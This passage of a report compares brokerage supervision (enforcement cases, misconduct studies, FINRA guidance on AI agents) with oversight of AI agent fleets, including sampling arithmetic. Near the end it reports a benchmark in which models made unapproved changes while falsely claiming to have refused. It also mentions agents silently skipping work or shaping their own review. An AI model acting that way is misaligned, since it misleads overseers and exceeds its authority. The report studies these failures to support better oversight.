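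Reviews that depend on activity can miss inactive accounts. Raymond James had promised clients who paid a regular advisory fee that it would check whether their accounts still suited them. Between January 2013 and September 2017 it failed to properly review 7,708 accounts that had made no trades for at least a year, while collecting about $4.9 million in fees from them. Surveillance software had no trades to flag in these accounts. An AI agent that silently stops doing part of its job, such as checking invoices for fraud, would be just as hard to detect from a list of suspicious actions. The deployer would have to check whether the agent had done the work expected of it.

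### Business outside the system

Even complete surveillance software can't scan a message that the firm never captured. The industry calls business messages on personal phones and unapproved apps "off-channel". In August 2024 the SEC penalised Raymond James & Associates for failing to keep such messages and ordered it to hire an independent consultant to examine its record-keeping and supervision. The SEC also found that the firm had failed to reasonably supervise employees who helped cause the violations (FINRA, 2025). Such cases have since become less of a priority, but firms must still keep the messages. InvestmentNews describes "a lighter regulatory outlook" and staffing disruptions at the SEC, although a compliance expert warned investment advisers not to expect a "free pass".

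Brokers carry their own phones, but an AI agent normally has only the connections that somebody has given it. The deployer would still have to check for unintended routes, such as a general web browser that the agent could use to post messages or create accounts.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

After Raymond James & Associates was penalized for off-channel messages, it had to apply to FINRA to remain a member, because a finding that a firm failed to supervise can disqualify it from the industry. It applied in September 2024, and FINRA was still dealing with the application a year later. FINRA's 2026 action against Reid & Rudiger, the restricted firm, followed a more traditional problem, excessive trading in customers' accounts. Both cases arose from people's conduct rather than from a fault in surveillance software.

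The SEC and FINRA now seem to be diverging. The SEC is bringing fewer cases and still emphasises individual accountability, while FINRA remains more interested in whether a firm's systems work. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA criticised badly set thresholds and weak testing, much the same defects it had found at Raymond James and Interactive Brokers years earlier.

FINRA is also easing some of its rules, but its routine examinations remain important for finding faults in software. At Wells Fargo Advisors, an examiner's question exposed a gap that the firm had missed for eight months. If the SEC brings fewer cases while FINRA keeps examining firms, regulators may still find such faults but impose fewer large penalties. Most companies that use AI agents outside finance have no comparable examiner.

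### How long the defects lasted

| Firm and defect | Period | Approximate length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS: missing transfer data and other failures | 2004 to April 2017 | 13 years | $14.5 million |
| Raymond James: weak email review | December 2007 to September 2017 | 10 years | $2 million |
| Interactive Brokers: too few analysts, faulty reports | January 2013 to September 2018 | 6 years | $38 million, including SEC and other penalties |
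| Morgan Stanley: missing data feeds | January 2011 to at least April 2016 | 5 years | $10 million, with other failures |
| Raymond James: unmonitored fund purchases | 2012 to 2017 | 5 years | $1.8 million, with other failures |
| Central States: unread alerts | December 2011 to December 2015 | 4 years | $400,000 |
| Wells Fargo Advisors: data missing on certain days | April 2017 to May 2019 | 2 years | $7 million, with the country codes |
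| Wells Fargo Advisors: mismatched country codes | January to September 2019 | 8 months | $7 million, with the missing data |

These periods show how long each defect lasted, which is not always how long it went unnoticed. Someone at Interactive Brokers noticed the staff shortage and the faulty reports years before the firm dealt with them. At Wells Fargo Advisors, the data fault had ended more than a year before the firm reported it. A company needs tests to find problems it doesn't know about, but tests don't help when managers already know about a problem and have decided not to pay to fix it.

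A deployer could easily ask itself the question FINRA asked Wells Fargo Advisors. Each week it could get a list of payments from the bank, pick out those that should have produced an alert under its own rules, and check that they did. It would need to do this often because the fleet of 200 agents in the earlier example, working around the clock, would take about 350 million actions in eight months.

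The fines look small given how long the failures lasted. Spread over almost ten years, Raymond James's $2 million fine for weak email review comes to about $200,000 a year, which might have paid for one or two extra reviewers. A firm that considered only the fine could reasonably decide to leave its review team understaffed. But fixing the failures often costs more than the fine. Raymond James had to examine years of old email, and Interactive Brokers had to hire dozens of people, bring in consultants and replace much of its software.

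### What the settlements leave out

Because settlements are negotiated, a firm may accept a finding it disagrees with to avoid a more expensive hearing, and a regulator may leave out an allegation it would struggle to prove. Regulators also reduce penalties for firms that cooperate or have already begun fixing the problem, as they did for Morgan Stanley, Interactive Brokers and Wells Fargo Advisors. The size of a fine is therefore a poor measure of how serious the failure was.

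The harm is usually uncertain too. Regulators can count the reports that Wells Fargo Advisors filed late, but do not say how much of the money was criminal or whether earlier reports would have stopped any crime. The 16 email conversations at Raymond James might also have looked less striking at the time, among thousands of ordinary messages, than they do in hindsight.

The long periods in the table may overstate how long defects usually last, because a defect that lasts ten years could be found in any of ten annual examinations, while one that a firm repairs within a week will probably never lead to a case. However, the worst gaps may still be undiscovered and therefore missing from the record.

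Some firms, particularly Raymond James, appear repeatedly in enforcement cases, but that does not prove they are worse than their competitors. Large firms have more brokers, more systems and more examinations, and a regulator that has found one problem may look harder for the next. A fair comparison would require knowing how many firms had similar systems that worked, which settlements do not show.

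## Statistical studies of broker misconduct and oversight

Economists have studied how common misconduct is among brokers and whether oversight reduces it, mostly using the employment and disciplinary records that FINRA collects and partly publishes on BrokerCheck. These studies test two assumptions behind risk-based review: that a firm can tell in advance which brokers are risky, and that people behave better when someone may check their work.

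### How often brokers reoffend

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) studied about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. BrokerCheck sorts the entries on a broker's record into 23 categories. The paper counted six as misconduct, including settled customer disputes and dismissals after allegations, and left out complaints that were pending, withdrawn or denied. In an average year, 0.60 per cent of brokers received a new misconduct entry, and 7.28 per cent had at least one on their record.

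Brokers reoffend far more often than chance would predict. Those with a misconduct entry stayed in the data for another 3.6 years on average. If misconduct were random, only about 2 per cent would have received a second entry in that time (1 − 0.994^3.6). Among brokers still registered, the actual share was 27 per cent, and the paper's abstract gives roughly a third. Medical malpractice has a similar yearly rate, about 1 per cent, but is much less concentrated, affecting more than half of US doctors at some point.

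A broker's risk of another entry also falls slowly after the first. It was 11 per cent in the first year, about 4 per cent in the fifth and 1.5 per cent in the ninth. FINRA sets no fixed length for heightened supervision, and these figures suggest that a one-year plan would often end too soon.

One episode can produce several entries over several years, which probably inflates the 11 per cent figure. A firm may also settle a weak complaint to avoid legal costs. But the pattern held when Egan and colleagues compared brokers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Overall, past offenders were about five times as likely as the average broker to offend again.

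Most new misconduct still comes from brokers with clean records. If the 7.28 per cent of brokers with past misconduct offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 36 per cent of new cases, and everyone else accounts for nearly two-thirds. This is a strong reason to keep sampling the email of brokers with clean records.

### How much harm comes from the riskiest fifth

A firm can use more than past misconduct to judge risk. Qureshi and Sokobin, who worked in FINRA's economics office, built a statistical model from BrokerCheck data on 181,133 brokers who first registered in 2000 or later and probably dealt with the public (*Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?*, 2015). They used one year's information to estimate each broker's chance of harming a customer in the next. They counted a complaint as harm if it led to an award or to a settlement above $10,000, or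 above $15,000 in later years.

Past awards, bankruptcies, criminal records, frequent job changes and time at an expelled firm all predicted harm. The fifth of brokers with the highest predicted risk accounted for 55.5 per cent of harm events, and the fifth with the lowest accounted for 3.8 per cent. The model did almost as well on brokers whose data the researchers had held back, where the fifth with the highest predicted risk accounted for 55.3 per cent of harm events.

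The model is useful for ranking brokers but poor at identifying the individuals who cause harm, because harm was rare. Each year, about 0.26 per cent of brokers had a harm event. Even in the riskiest fifth, the rate was only about 0.7 per cent, or one broker in 138. A firm whose 1,000 brokers matched these averages could expect two or three harm events a year, including one or two from its 200 riskiest brokers.

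When Qureshi and Sokobin flagged every broker with above-average risk, they caught 71 per cent of harm events but raised more than 176 false alarms for each correct prediction. Dismissing people on that basis would be absurd, but reading more of their email is easier to justify. If a broker sends 60 emails a day, raising the sample from 5 to 10 per cent means reading three more, which takes the firm about three minutes a day if the flag is mistaken.

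Adding colleagues' records improved the model: the fifth of brokers it ranked as riskiest now accounted for 58.9 per cent of the harm. Adding exam scores did not help, and neither did adding a group of unpublished disciplinary records that included internal reviews and dismissed cases. FINRA counts some internal investigations when it identifies high-risk firms under Rule 4111, so this is mild evidence against that part of its formula.

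McCann, Qin and Yan (2016), in *How Widespread and Predictable is Stock Broker Misconduct?*, object that Qureshi and Sokobin's FINRA study left out 85 per cent of brokers, including the longest-serving ones. Using the same definition of harm, they found 27,494 brokers with harm events, compared with 2,349 in the FINRA study. Long-serving brokers have had more time to attract complaints, which explains some of the gap, but the lower figure is still a poor measure of how common harm is.

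McCann and colleagues, who work for a litigation consultancy, also call BrokerCheck "worthless" to investors because it shows them one broker at a time. They don't dispute that the full data can predict harm, and their own models also predicted better when they included information about co-workers. This limitation therefore matters much less to FINRA, which holds the whole database, than to an investor choosing a broker.

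### When the record is incomplete

Brokers can ask an arbitrator to delete a customer's or firm's allegation from their record, a process called expungement. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, found 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12 per cent of such allegations. Arbitrators approved 84 per cent of the requests they decided on the merits.

Some expunged allegations were presumably false, and deleting them made the record more accurate. But brokers with an earlier expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so many deleted entries would have helped to predict it. Expungement also removes the entry from the database that regulators use, so examiners have less information. A company could similarly lose useful evidence if it erased an AI agent's incident history each time an engineer marked a fault as fixed.

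Undetected misconduct causes a different distortion. Suppose two groups of brokers break the rules equally often, but the firm reads half of one group's email and 5 per cent of the other's. The firm will find ten times as many violations in the first group, and may take this as proof that it was right to watch that group more closely. Customer complaints are less prone to this problem because they don't depend on which emails the firm reads. They are the only measure of harm in Qureshi and Sokobin's study. A firm that relies on its own findings can avoid the problem by comparing the groups only on a random sample of email drawn at the same rate from each.

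### Misconduct spreads between colleagues

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) used 483 mergers between brokerage firms from 1999 to 2011 to separate co-workers' influence on misconduct from the possibility that dishonest people choose to work together. When two merging firms each have an office in Boston, the merger may combine them and give the brokers new colleagues they did not choose. If one firm's Boston office has a history of fraud, the study can test whether the other firm's Boston brokers then behave worse than their colleagues in Chicago, whose new co-workers have clean records.

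After a merger, brokers were 38 per cent more likely to commit fraud in the next three years if their new colleagues had an above-average history of it. The researchers then simulated 5,000 random reassignments of brokers to branches, and none produced an effect as large as the real one. The result was almost identical when they left out everyone with a sales supervisor's licence, which suggests that the influence came from peers and not just from bad managers.

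The study assumes that firms did not choose merger partners because of fraud at particular branches. It also relies largely on customer complaints, so some of the conduct it counts as fraud may have been negligence. A later summary, *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), puts the increase at 37 per cent and estimates that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases among co-workers. On that estimate, a firm that prevented ten cases would prevent about six more.

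The merger finding supports the idea behind the Taping Rule, that a broker's former colleagues are a reason for closer review. It is also a weak human counterpart to correlated errors among AI agents. Only 1.8 per cent of brokers in the merger sample committed fraud in the three years after a merger, so a 38 per cent increase adds less than one percentage point. Almost all brokers with bad colleagues had no recorded fraud, whereas copies of one AI model can share a fault from the start without any contact.

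### Does more oversight reduce misconduct?

A change in US law provides some evidence about weaker oversight. In January 2012, the Dodd-Frank Act moved investment advisers managing $25 million to $100 million from SEC to state supervision, except in New York and Wyoming. These firms give investment advice and are not brokerages, although many of their staff are also brokers. The firms' legal duties to clients stayed the same.

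Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared complaints against investment advisers that moved out of SEC oversight with those against similar firms that stayed. The annual complaint rate for the firms that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30 to 40 per cent of the average rate.

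The increase in complaints was largest where regulators had fewer resources and where advisers were far from the regulator's office. This is the opposite of what would be expected if complaints rose because state regulators were better at encouraging clients to come forward. The increase was also larger among advisers with past complaints. After the change, the SEC had fewer of these firms to oversee and may have supervised the comparison group differently, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The study also concerns regulators, who visit a firm occasionally, rather than principals, who review its work every day.

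Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter studied supervisors inside firms in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct* (2020), a draft of a paper published in 2024. They used supervisors' moves between firms to separate a supervisor's influence from the employer's. The identity of a branch's supervisor explained 2.3 times as much of the variation in misconduct as the identity of the firm that owned it. In their strictest test, which compared supervisors at the same firm in the same year, the two mattered about equally.

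The differences between supervisors were large. The gap between supervisors at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.75 percentage points, compared with an average of 1 per cent of a branch's staff involved in misconduct each year. This is consistent with the Dean Witter case, in which the firm's software raised the right alerts but the branch manager dismissed them.

Kowaleski and colleagues identified supervisors by their licence, and some licence holders may not have been supervising anyone. The study also does not show that reading more email helps. Supervisors also influenced which people with bad records joined or left the branch, so a good supervisor may prevent misconduct partly by not hiring people who would commit it. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is choosing the model and its permissions carefully before any review begins.

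The clearest evidence on monitoring comes from outside finance. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The experiment raised the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent in some villages. Engineers independently estimated what each road should have cost, and missing spending was the gap between that estimate and the village's official accounts. It fell by eight percentage points where an audit was certain. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average.

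Olken's measure of wrongdoing did not depend on what the auditors found, which avoids the main weakness of the broker studies. But the experiment compared light sampling with a certain audit, and a brokerage firm is more likely to be choosing between audit rates of 5 and 10 per cent. If the effect were proportional, the extra five percentage points would reduce missing spending by only about 0.4 percentage points. There is no particular reason to expect this, since people may treat a certain audit quite differently from one that is only possible.

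### Deterrence and the random sample

In the working paper, Olken attributes the reduction to announcing the higher chance of an audit. Officials who expected an audit had a reason to steal less. Randomly reviewing brokers' email could deter misconduct in the same way, so a firm may benefit even from reviews that find nothing.

Brokers' penalties are often milder than they look, which weakens deterrence. About half of brokers lose their jobs after misconduct, but Egan and colleagues found that 44 per cent of these brokers get another job in the industry within a year, typically at a firm that pays less and employs more past offenders. Firms may have a commercial reason to hire them, since research cited in *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) found that much of the money an adviser manages moves with the adviser to a new firm.

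Expungement can weaken the penalty further. FINRA gives the parties a random list of possible arbitrators, and some lists are more lenient than others. Honigsberg and Jacob used this randomness to compare otherwise similar brokers. Those whose requests succeeded went on to have 0.31 more years with an allegation, counting any they later expunged. One possible reason is that FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely and a deleted offence no longer counts. But much of the increase came from further successful expungements, so some brokers may have learned that the process works.

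An AI agent may not respond to the threat of review at all. Suppose a group of brokers and a group of AI agents would each commit 100 violations a year without review. The prospect of a 5 per cent sample deters 20 of the brokers' violations but has no effect on the agents' behaviour. Assume too that reviewers recognise every violation they see.

| | Brokers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Violations without review | 100 | 100 |
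| Prevented by the prospect of review | 20 | 0 |
| Found in the 5% sample | 4 | 5 |
| Neither prevented nor found | 76 | 95 |

The sample deals with 24 violations by brokers but only five by agents. To match the brokers' total by detection alone, the company would have to review 24 per cent of its agents' actions. The figures are invented, but a sampling rate that works for brokers could be too low for agents.

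Correction may make up for some of this, since one repair can fix a fault in every copy. But the company benefits this way only if it investigates the cause of each error rather than just reversing the bad payment.

Training could also have an effect similar to deterrence. If a developer retrains a model on review results, the next version may make fewer of the errors that reviewers penalised. But a broker can be deterred before anyone finds a violation, while this kind of training depends on what reviewers find. It would not correct errors they failed to recognise, and it could teach the model to produce work that merely looks acceptable to them.

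A company could also tell its agents that an auditor may check their work. This might change their behaviour, because AI models respond to their instructions. The company could test whether it does by giving agents the same tasks with and without the warning and checking all the results.

### A trial of sampling rates

None of these studies varied the share of messages that a firm reads, so a compliance officer can't learn from them whether reading 10 per cent is better than reading 5. A large firm could find out by randomly assigning branches to different rates. It would need a separate measure of misconduct, such as customer complaints or an equally thorough audit of every branch, because a branch that reads more messages will find more violations even if its brokers behave no worse.

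A trial of a higher sampling rate would have to be very large because recorded misconduct is rare. The higher rate might, for example, cut the share of brokers with a new misconduct entry each year by a fifth, from 0.60 to 0.48 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a one-year trial would need about 58,000 brokers in each group by a standard calculation, and more if brokers in the same branch tend to behave alike. The largest firms in Egan and colleagues' data had just over 30,000 brokers, so several firms would have to take part, or FINRA would have to organise the trial.

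A similar trial with AI agents would be much easier. A company could run thousands of copies on test tasks with known answers, then compare how many errors remained at each sampling rate. It could also repeat the trial whenever the model changed, which no brokerage firm could do with its staff.

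## What FINRA tells firms about generative AI and AI agents

FINRA has so far mainly applied its existing rules to AI. Between June 2024 and December 2026 it published a notice, two annual oversight reports and a post about AI agents. These contain many suggestions for brokerage firms and almost no new obligations. They leave open whether a firm should supervise an AI agent as software or as a member of staff.

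### The 2024 notice

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) covers generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content in response to prompts. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so they apply to these systems "just as they apply when member firms use any other technology or tool". If Dana's firm uses a chatbot to answer customers, the chatbot's messages must meet the same content standards as Dana's.

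FINRA states that the notice creates no new requirements. Rule 3110 already requires firms to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. If a firm uses generative AI within that system, for example to review email, FINRA says its policies should address the model's reliability and accuracy, data privacy and integrity, and "model risk management". FINRA also says the firm should evaluate any AI tool before using it.

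The rules cover tools a firm buys as well as tools it builds, including AI features inside products it already has. If a vendor adds a drafting assistant to the firm's email program in a routine update, brokers could be using generative AI before anyone has evaluated it.

Model risk management comes from banking, where staff independent of a model's developers test the model and monitor its results. In April 2026, bank regulators replaced the main US guidance, which had been in place for more than a decade. Ren and colleagues point out that the new version excludes generative AI and AI agents. Current bank guidance therefore doesn't give brokerage firms a ready-made method for managing the systems FINRA had in mind.

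In 2024 FINRA seems to have thought of AI mainly as an assistant. One of its examples is a tool that summarises possible evidence of insider trading for a firm's "(human) compliance personnel". FINRA also invited firms to ask for an interpretation where a rule was unclear and to suggest rule changes. In Notice 26-14, it proposed a change to its rules on approving retail communications.

### The 2026 report and the first warnings about agents

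FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously performing and completing tasks on behalf of a user", which can plan and act without predefined rules. This definition would cover a system that works out for itself which accounts need attention, but not a program that rebalances accounts by a fixed formula.

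FINRA lists seven risks of AI agents. Agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give them, or mishandle sensitive data. They may take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. They may lack the necessary knowledge of the securities business, or pursue a badly designed goal. They also have the usual faults of generative AI, such as bias and hallucination (presenting false information as fact).

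A principal would recognise several of these risks from supervising people, since brokers sometimes exceed their authority and new ones know little about the business. But new brokers have to pass licensing exams, and FINRA sets none for agents. The nearest substitute in the report is the firm's own testing, which FINRA says should be "robust" and cover what a model can do, where it fails and how accurate it is.

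FINRA suggests that firms keep monitoring a model's prompts and outputs after testing it, for example by storing logs and recording which version of the model they used and when. For agents, it suggests that firms consider how to monitor access to systems and data, where to involve a person, how to track actions and decisions, and how to restrict what an agent can do. In a separate section on vendors, FINRA describes firms that keep an inventory of their vendors' software, including the version, and adjust default settings to fit their legal obligations. Both practices would help a firm notice an AI feature added in an update.

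FINRA warns readers not to infer that it requires any practice in the report that goes beyond existing rules. In the 2024 notice, it wrote that a firm's policies for AI used in supervision "should address" the model's reliability and accuracy, but in the report it softened this to "may consider". A firm's lawyers would cite the later wording, but the change probably makes little practical difference. A firm that had never checked how many bad emails its AI missed would still struggle to show that its system was reasonably designed.

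Law firms have generally told their clients to act on the report anyway. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) takes the report to mean firms should change their written supervisory procedures, where necessary, to suit the technology they use. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) concludes that FINRA accepts generative AI is here to stay.

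### What firms were doing with agents in January 2026

FINRA followed the report with a post on January 27, 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). In the post, Ruppert describes what FINRA's staff learned from talking to "numerous" firms about agents. He says firms were moving from discussion to "early practical deployment", but he does not say how many were using agents.

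He describes six types of agent that the industry was beginning to explore. Some hold conversations, write and test software, or run routine business processes. Others look for fraud, monitor trading for market manipulation and insider trading, or devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. Firms could therefore use agents both to trade and to supervise trading, and one agent could clear an alert triggered by another's trade.

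Ruppert also notes that agents may lack the "transparency and predictability that traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". Some brokers lack them too, as Gruttadauria's 15 years of undetected theft show, but principals at least have long experience of how brokers tend to misbehave.

The post creates no new requirements either. Ruppert asked firms to tell FINRA how they were using agents and to stay in touch as their plans developed, so that FINRA could use what it learned in future guidance.

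### The 2027 report's safeguards

FINRA's next oversight report, published on December 7, 2026, has more specific advice. The safeguards it suggests, according to Almazora, include:

- narrow access to the firm's systems
- no access to systems for trading, making payments or modifying accounts
- detailed logs of what the agent does
- clear authority to shut the agent down

About a quarter of member firms, or roughly 800, now report using generative AI, double the share of a year earlier. The figure covers every use, from summarising a document to running an agent, so the share using agents is presumably smaller. Because the figure relies on what firms report, it would miss a broker who used a chatbot without telling anyone.

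FINRA is particularly concerned that agents may drift beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) similarly argues that a chain of AI tasks can be riskier than the sum of its steps. This is true if an early mistake makes later ones more likely or more harmful, as when an agent invents a customer's instruction and then plans a series of trades around it. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is slightly less than the sum of the chances at each step. For an agent that takes ten steps with a 1 per cent chance of error at each, it is 9.6 per cent.

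Such errors are a good reason to keep detailed logs. Ren and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a trading agent that reads a false headline about a company on the first day and records in its memory that the company's outlook is good. The agent buys shares on the third and fifth days, and a loss leads to a review on the ninth. A reviewer who looked only at the last order would see a plausible reason for it. To find the cause of the loss, the reviewer would need to know what was in the agent's memory, when it got there and which orders relied on it.

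Keeping agents out of trading and payment systems is the strictest of the suggestions. It prevents some kinds of harm, whereas a log only helps someone investigate afterwards. But if FINRA means the restriction to apply to every agent, it would rule out the trade execution agents that Ruppert described in January. It also wouldn't stop an agent from preparing a payment instruction that an employee approves without reading properly.

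Sam, the engineer in charge of 300 refund agents, would need clear shutdown authority to pause them without first persuading the head of operations.

### Is an agent a tool, a control or a member of staff?

Rule 3110 gives firms a general duty to supervise their "associated persons", broadly the people who run or work in their securities business. An AI agent is not a person, so this duty does not directly cover it.

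Other parts of the rule apply to an activity whoever carries it out, which narrows the gap. A principal must review all the firm's transactions, including any that an AI agent places. The firm must also look for complaints in its correspondence with the public, whether Dana or a chatbot receives them.

The gap matters most for work that is neither a transaction nor a message. For example, an agent cleaning up customer records might mistakenly classify a retail customer's account as institutional, as Glantz did deliberately with a widow's account. The firm would be responsible for its records, but it is much less clear which person should have been supervising the agent.

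The simplest answer is to treat the agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for what it does. If Dana told the agent to tidy her customer list, the firm would treat the agent's changes as hers, and her principal would supervise them along with the rest of her work. FINRA's comparison of AI with "any other technology or tool" fits this view.

So does the general law of agency, which governs people who act on others' behalf. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in this legal sense. He cites the Restatement, an influential summary of US agency law, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), one reason for the distinction is that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to work under someone else's control.

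Some agents have no obvious user. If a firm's operations department runs 200 agents overnight on a schedule, the user might be the engineer who set them up, the head of operations or nobody in particular. Blaming the user also becomes less fair as agents make more decisions that their users couldn't have foreseen. The Restatement describes the law only "at present", and Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law could strengthen as agents become more autonomous.

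An agent that sorts surveillance alerts fits better as part of the supervisory system. In its 2024 notice, FINRA took this approach to AI that reviews email, and under Notice 14-10 the principal was already responsible for the criteria that surveillance software uses. The firm would test the agent as it tests its other controls. But this approach makes little sense for an agent that trades or deals with customers, because the supervisory system exists to check that kind of work.

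Some lawyers and researchers go further and compare agents with staff. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) says FINRA wants firms to apply the same controls to an agent's actions as to "any associated person performing a comparable function". *Type-Checked Compliance* claims that FINRA requires firms to supervise generative AI as rigorously as human communications.

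Both overstate FINRA's position. The generative AI section of its 2026 report contains no such requirement. FINRA suggests only that firms may need supervisory processes "specific to the type and scope" of each agent, which points towards controls designed for each agent rather than copied from those for staff.

Snell & Wilmer's practical advice is better than its account of FINRA's position. It recommends that firms define what an agent may do and when it must escalate to a person. It also recommends logging the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final output, and asking vendors whether any feature can change internal records or send messages. Its suggestion to use confidence scores to trigger a review is riskier if the scores come from the agent itself. Ren and colleagues warn that agents' stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Relying on it would let the agent influence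 which of its actions get reviewed, much as Raymond James let brokers choose which emails their managers saw.

A firm could not treat an agent entirely like a broker anyway, since some requirements, such as attending the annual compliance meeting, would achieve nothing for an agent. The practice most worth borrowing is to assign each agent to a named supervisor, which a firm can do whatever the agent's legal status. Dana's own principal could supervise her drafting assistant, and the principal in charge of surveillance could supervise an agent that sorts alerts. An agent that deals with customers by itself could be supervised by a principal who knows that business. If an agent then changed the wrong account, the firm would know who was responsible for supervising it, even if the agent's legal status was still in dispute.

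### Must a person validate every action?

In its 2024 notice and 2026 report, FINRA neither required a person to approve each of an agent's actions nor said that reviewing a sample would be enough. The most relevant wording is in the two oversight reports.

| FINRA's wording | Where it appears | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" | List of risks, 2026 report | Unapproved action is a risk to manage, but FINRA does not prohibit it |
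| "where to have 'human in the loop' agent oversight protocols or practices" | Questions for firms, 2026 report | Firms choose the points at which a person steps in |
| "performing regular checks for errors or bias" | Advice on monitoring, 2026 report | Periodic checks may be acceptable |
| "minimal or no human validation" | Description of risky agents, 2027 report, quoted by Almazora | Less validation means more risk, but FINRA sets no minimum |

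The word "where" is the best evidence that firms may be selective, since a firm that had to validate everything would not need to decide where to involve a person. On the most natural reading, a firm may sample an agent's work wherever Rule 3110 would let it sample a broker's.

Some activities have stricter rules. If an agent wrote a promotional message for more than 25 retail customers, a principal would normally have to approve it before use, at least until FINRA changes Rule 2210. If an agent traded, the firm's risk-based system would still have to cover every transaction, even if nobody examined most of them in detail.

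A cautious lawyer might read the guidance more strictly. FINRA lists the lack of human approval first among its risks, and a regulator could cite that against a firm after a large loss. Debevoise warns of significant regulatory risk if a firm hands investment decisions to agents without "meaningful human oversight and review". But meaningful review doesn't have to cover every action, and a person who approves hundreds of actions an hour is unlikely to review any of them meaningfully.

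The choice of where to involve a person makes a large difference to the workload. Suppose a firm's agents prepare 400 account transfers a day, each in 12 steps:

- Approving every step at 30 seconds each would take 40 hours a day.
- Approving only the finished transfers, at two minutes each, would take about 13 hours.
- Approving the 40 largest transfers and a random 5 per cent of the rest, or 58 in all, would take just under two hours.

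Under the second option, a person reviews every transfer at the last point when it is easy to stop. The third option leaves 342 transfers a day unreviewed. Whether that is reasonable depends on how easily the firm could reverse a bad transfer and how much harm a fault could do if it affected many small transfers at once.

Limiting agents' access, as FINRA suggests, would make sampling easier to defend. If agents could only prepare transfers, and a separate system blocked any transfer to an unapproved account, the firm would no longer rely mainly on sampling to protect against theft. Reviewers would mostly be looking for errors that the firm could still correct.

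Even then, a firm would have to decide how large a sample to take. FINRA sets no minimum percentage for reviewing brokers' email, and its 2026 report sets none for agents.

### The SEC's priorities for 2027

The SEC has said less about supervising agents. On October 23, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, listing brokerage firms' supervision and "super intelligence and other advanced technologies" as separate areas of focus. It did not explain in the announcement how firms should supervise AI agents.

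Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The SEC's use of the term therefore does not mean that it is concerned only with systems far more capable than today's.

The SEC emphasises attacks from outside the firm. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that examiners will look closely at how firms defend themselves against AI-powered cyberattacks, including deepfakes such as a fake voicemail from a chief executive authorising an urgent payment. According to a law firm that Hunter cites, the previous year's priorities put more weight on whether firms described their own use of AI accurately.

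The SEC also plans to use AI in its own examinations, which could help examiners find more violations. It has told its staff that AI should supplement their judgement and not replace it.

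## What sampling can and cannot detect in a fleet of agents

FINRA lets brokerage firms decide how much to sample, and companies with fleets of AI agents have no official figure to copy. They can use probability theory to estimate how likely a sample is to catch a violation and how much harm may occur first, but not to determine how much they should sample. The fleets, fault rates and losses in these examples are hypothetical unless they come from a named study or case.

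### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose a company's agents commit *k* violations, and the company reviews a random share *f* of all their actions. Each violation has a 1 − *f* chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all of them are left out is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of actions reviewed | 1 violation | 20 violations | 100 violations |
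|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

Random sampling is much better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones, however serious. At a 5 per cent sampling rate, reviewers will probably miss a single leaked customer file but will almost certainly notice a fault that leaks a hundred.

The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every violation in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only 80 per cent, a 5 per cent sample works like a 4 per cent one, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 violations falls from 64 to 56 per cent.

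Failures are hardest to recognize when the reviewer has only the agent's own account. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine AI models on tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems and compared the database before and after each run. One task required the agent to stop until a board had approved a change. Llama 3.3 made the change anyway in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused, so a reviewer who read only the transcripts would have passed all 12.

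The chance of detection also depends on how the violations are spread. If reviewers sample whole sessions instead of single actions, and all 20 violations occur in one session, a 5 per cent sample has a 5 per cent chance of catching them, not 64 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to testing before deployment. An agent that causes damage in a share *p* of its runs will pass all *k* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The most capable model Khurdi tested, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, or 16 per cent. At that rate, a single test would miss the fault 84 per cent of the time, and a tester would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce frequent damage, so the 16 per cent rate should not be used to estimate damage in ordinary work.

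### What a clean sample rules out

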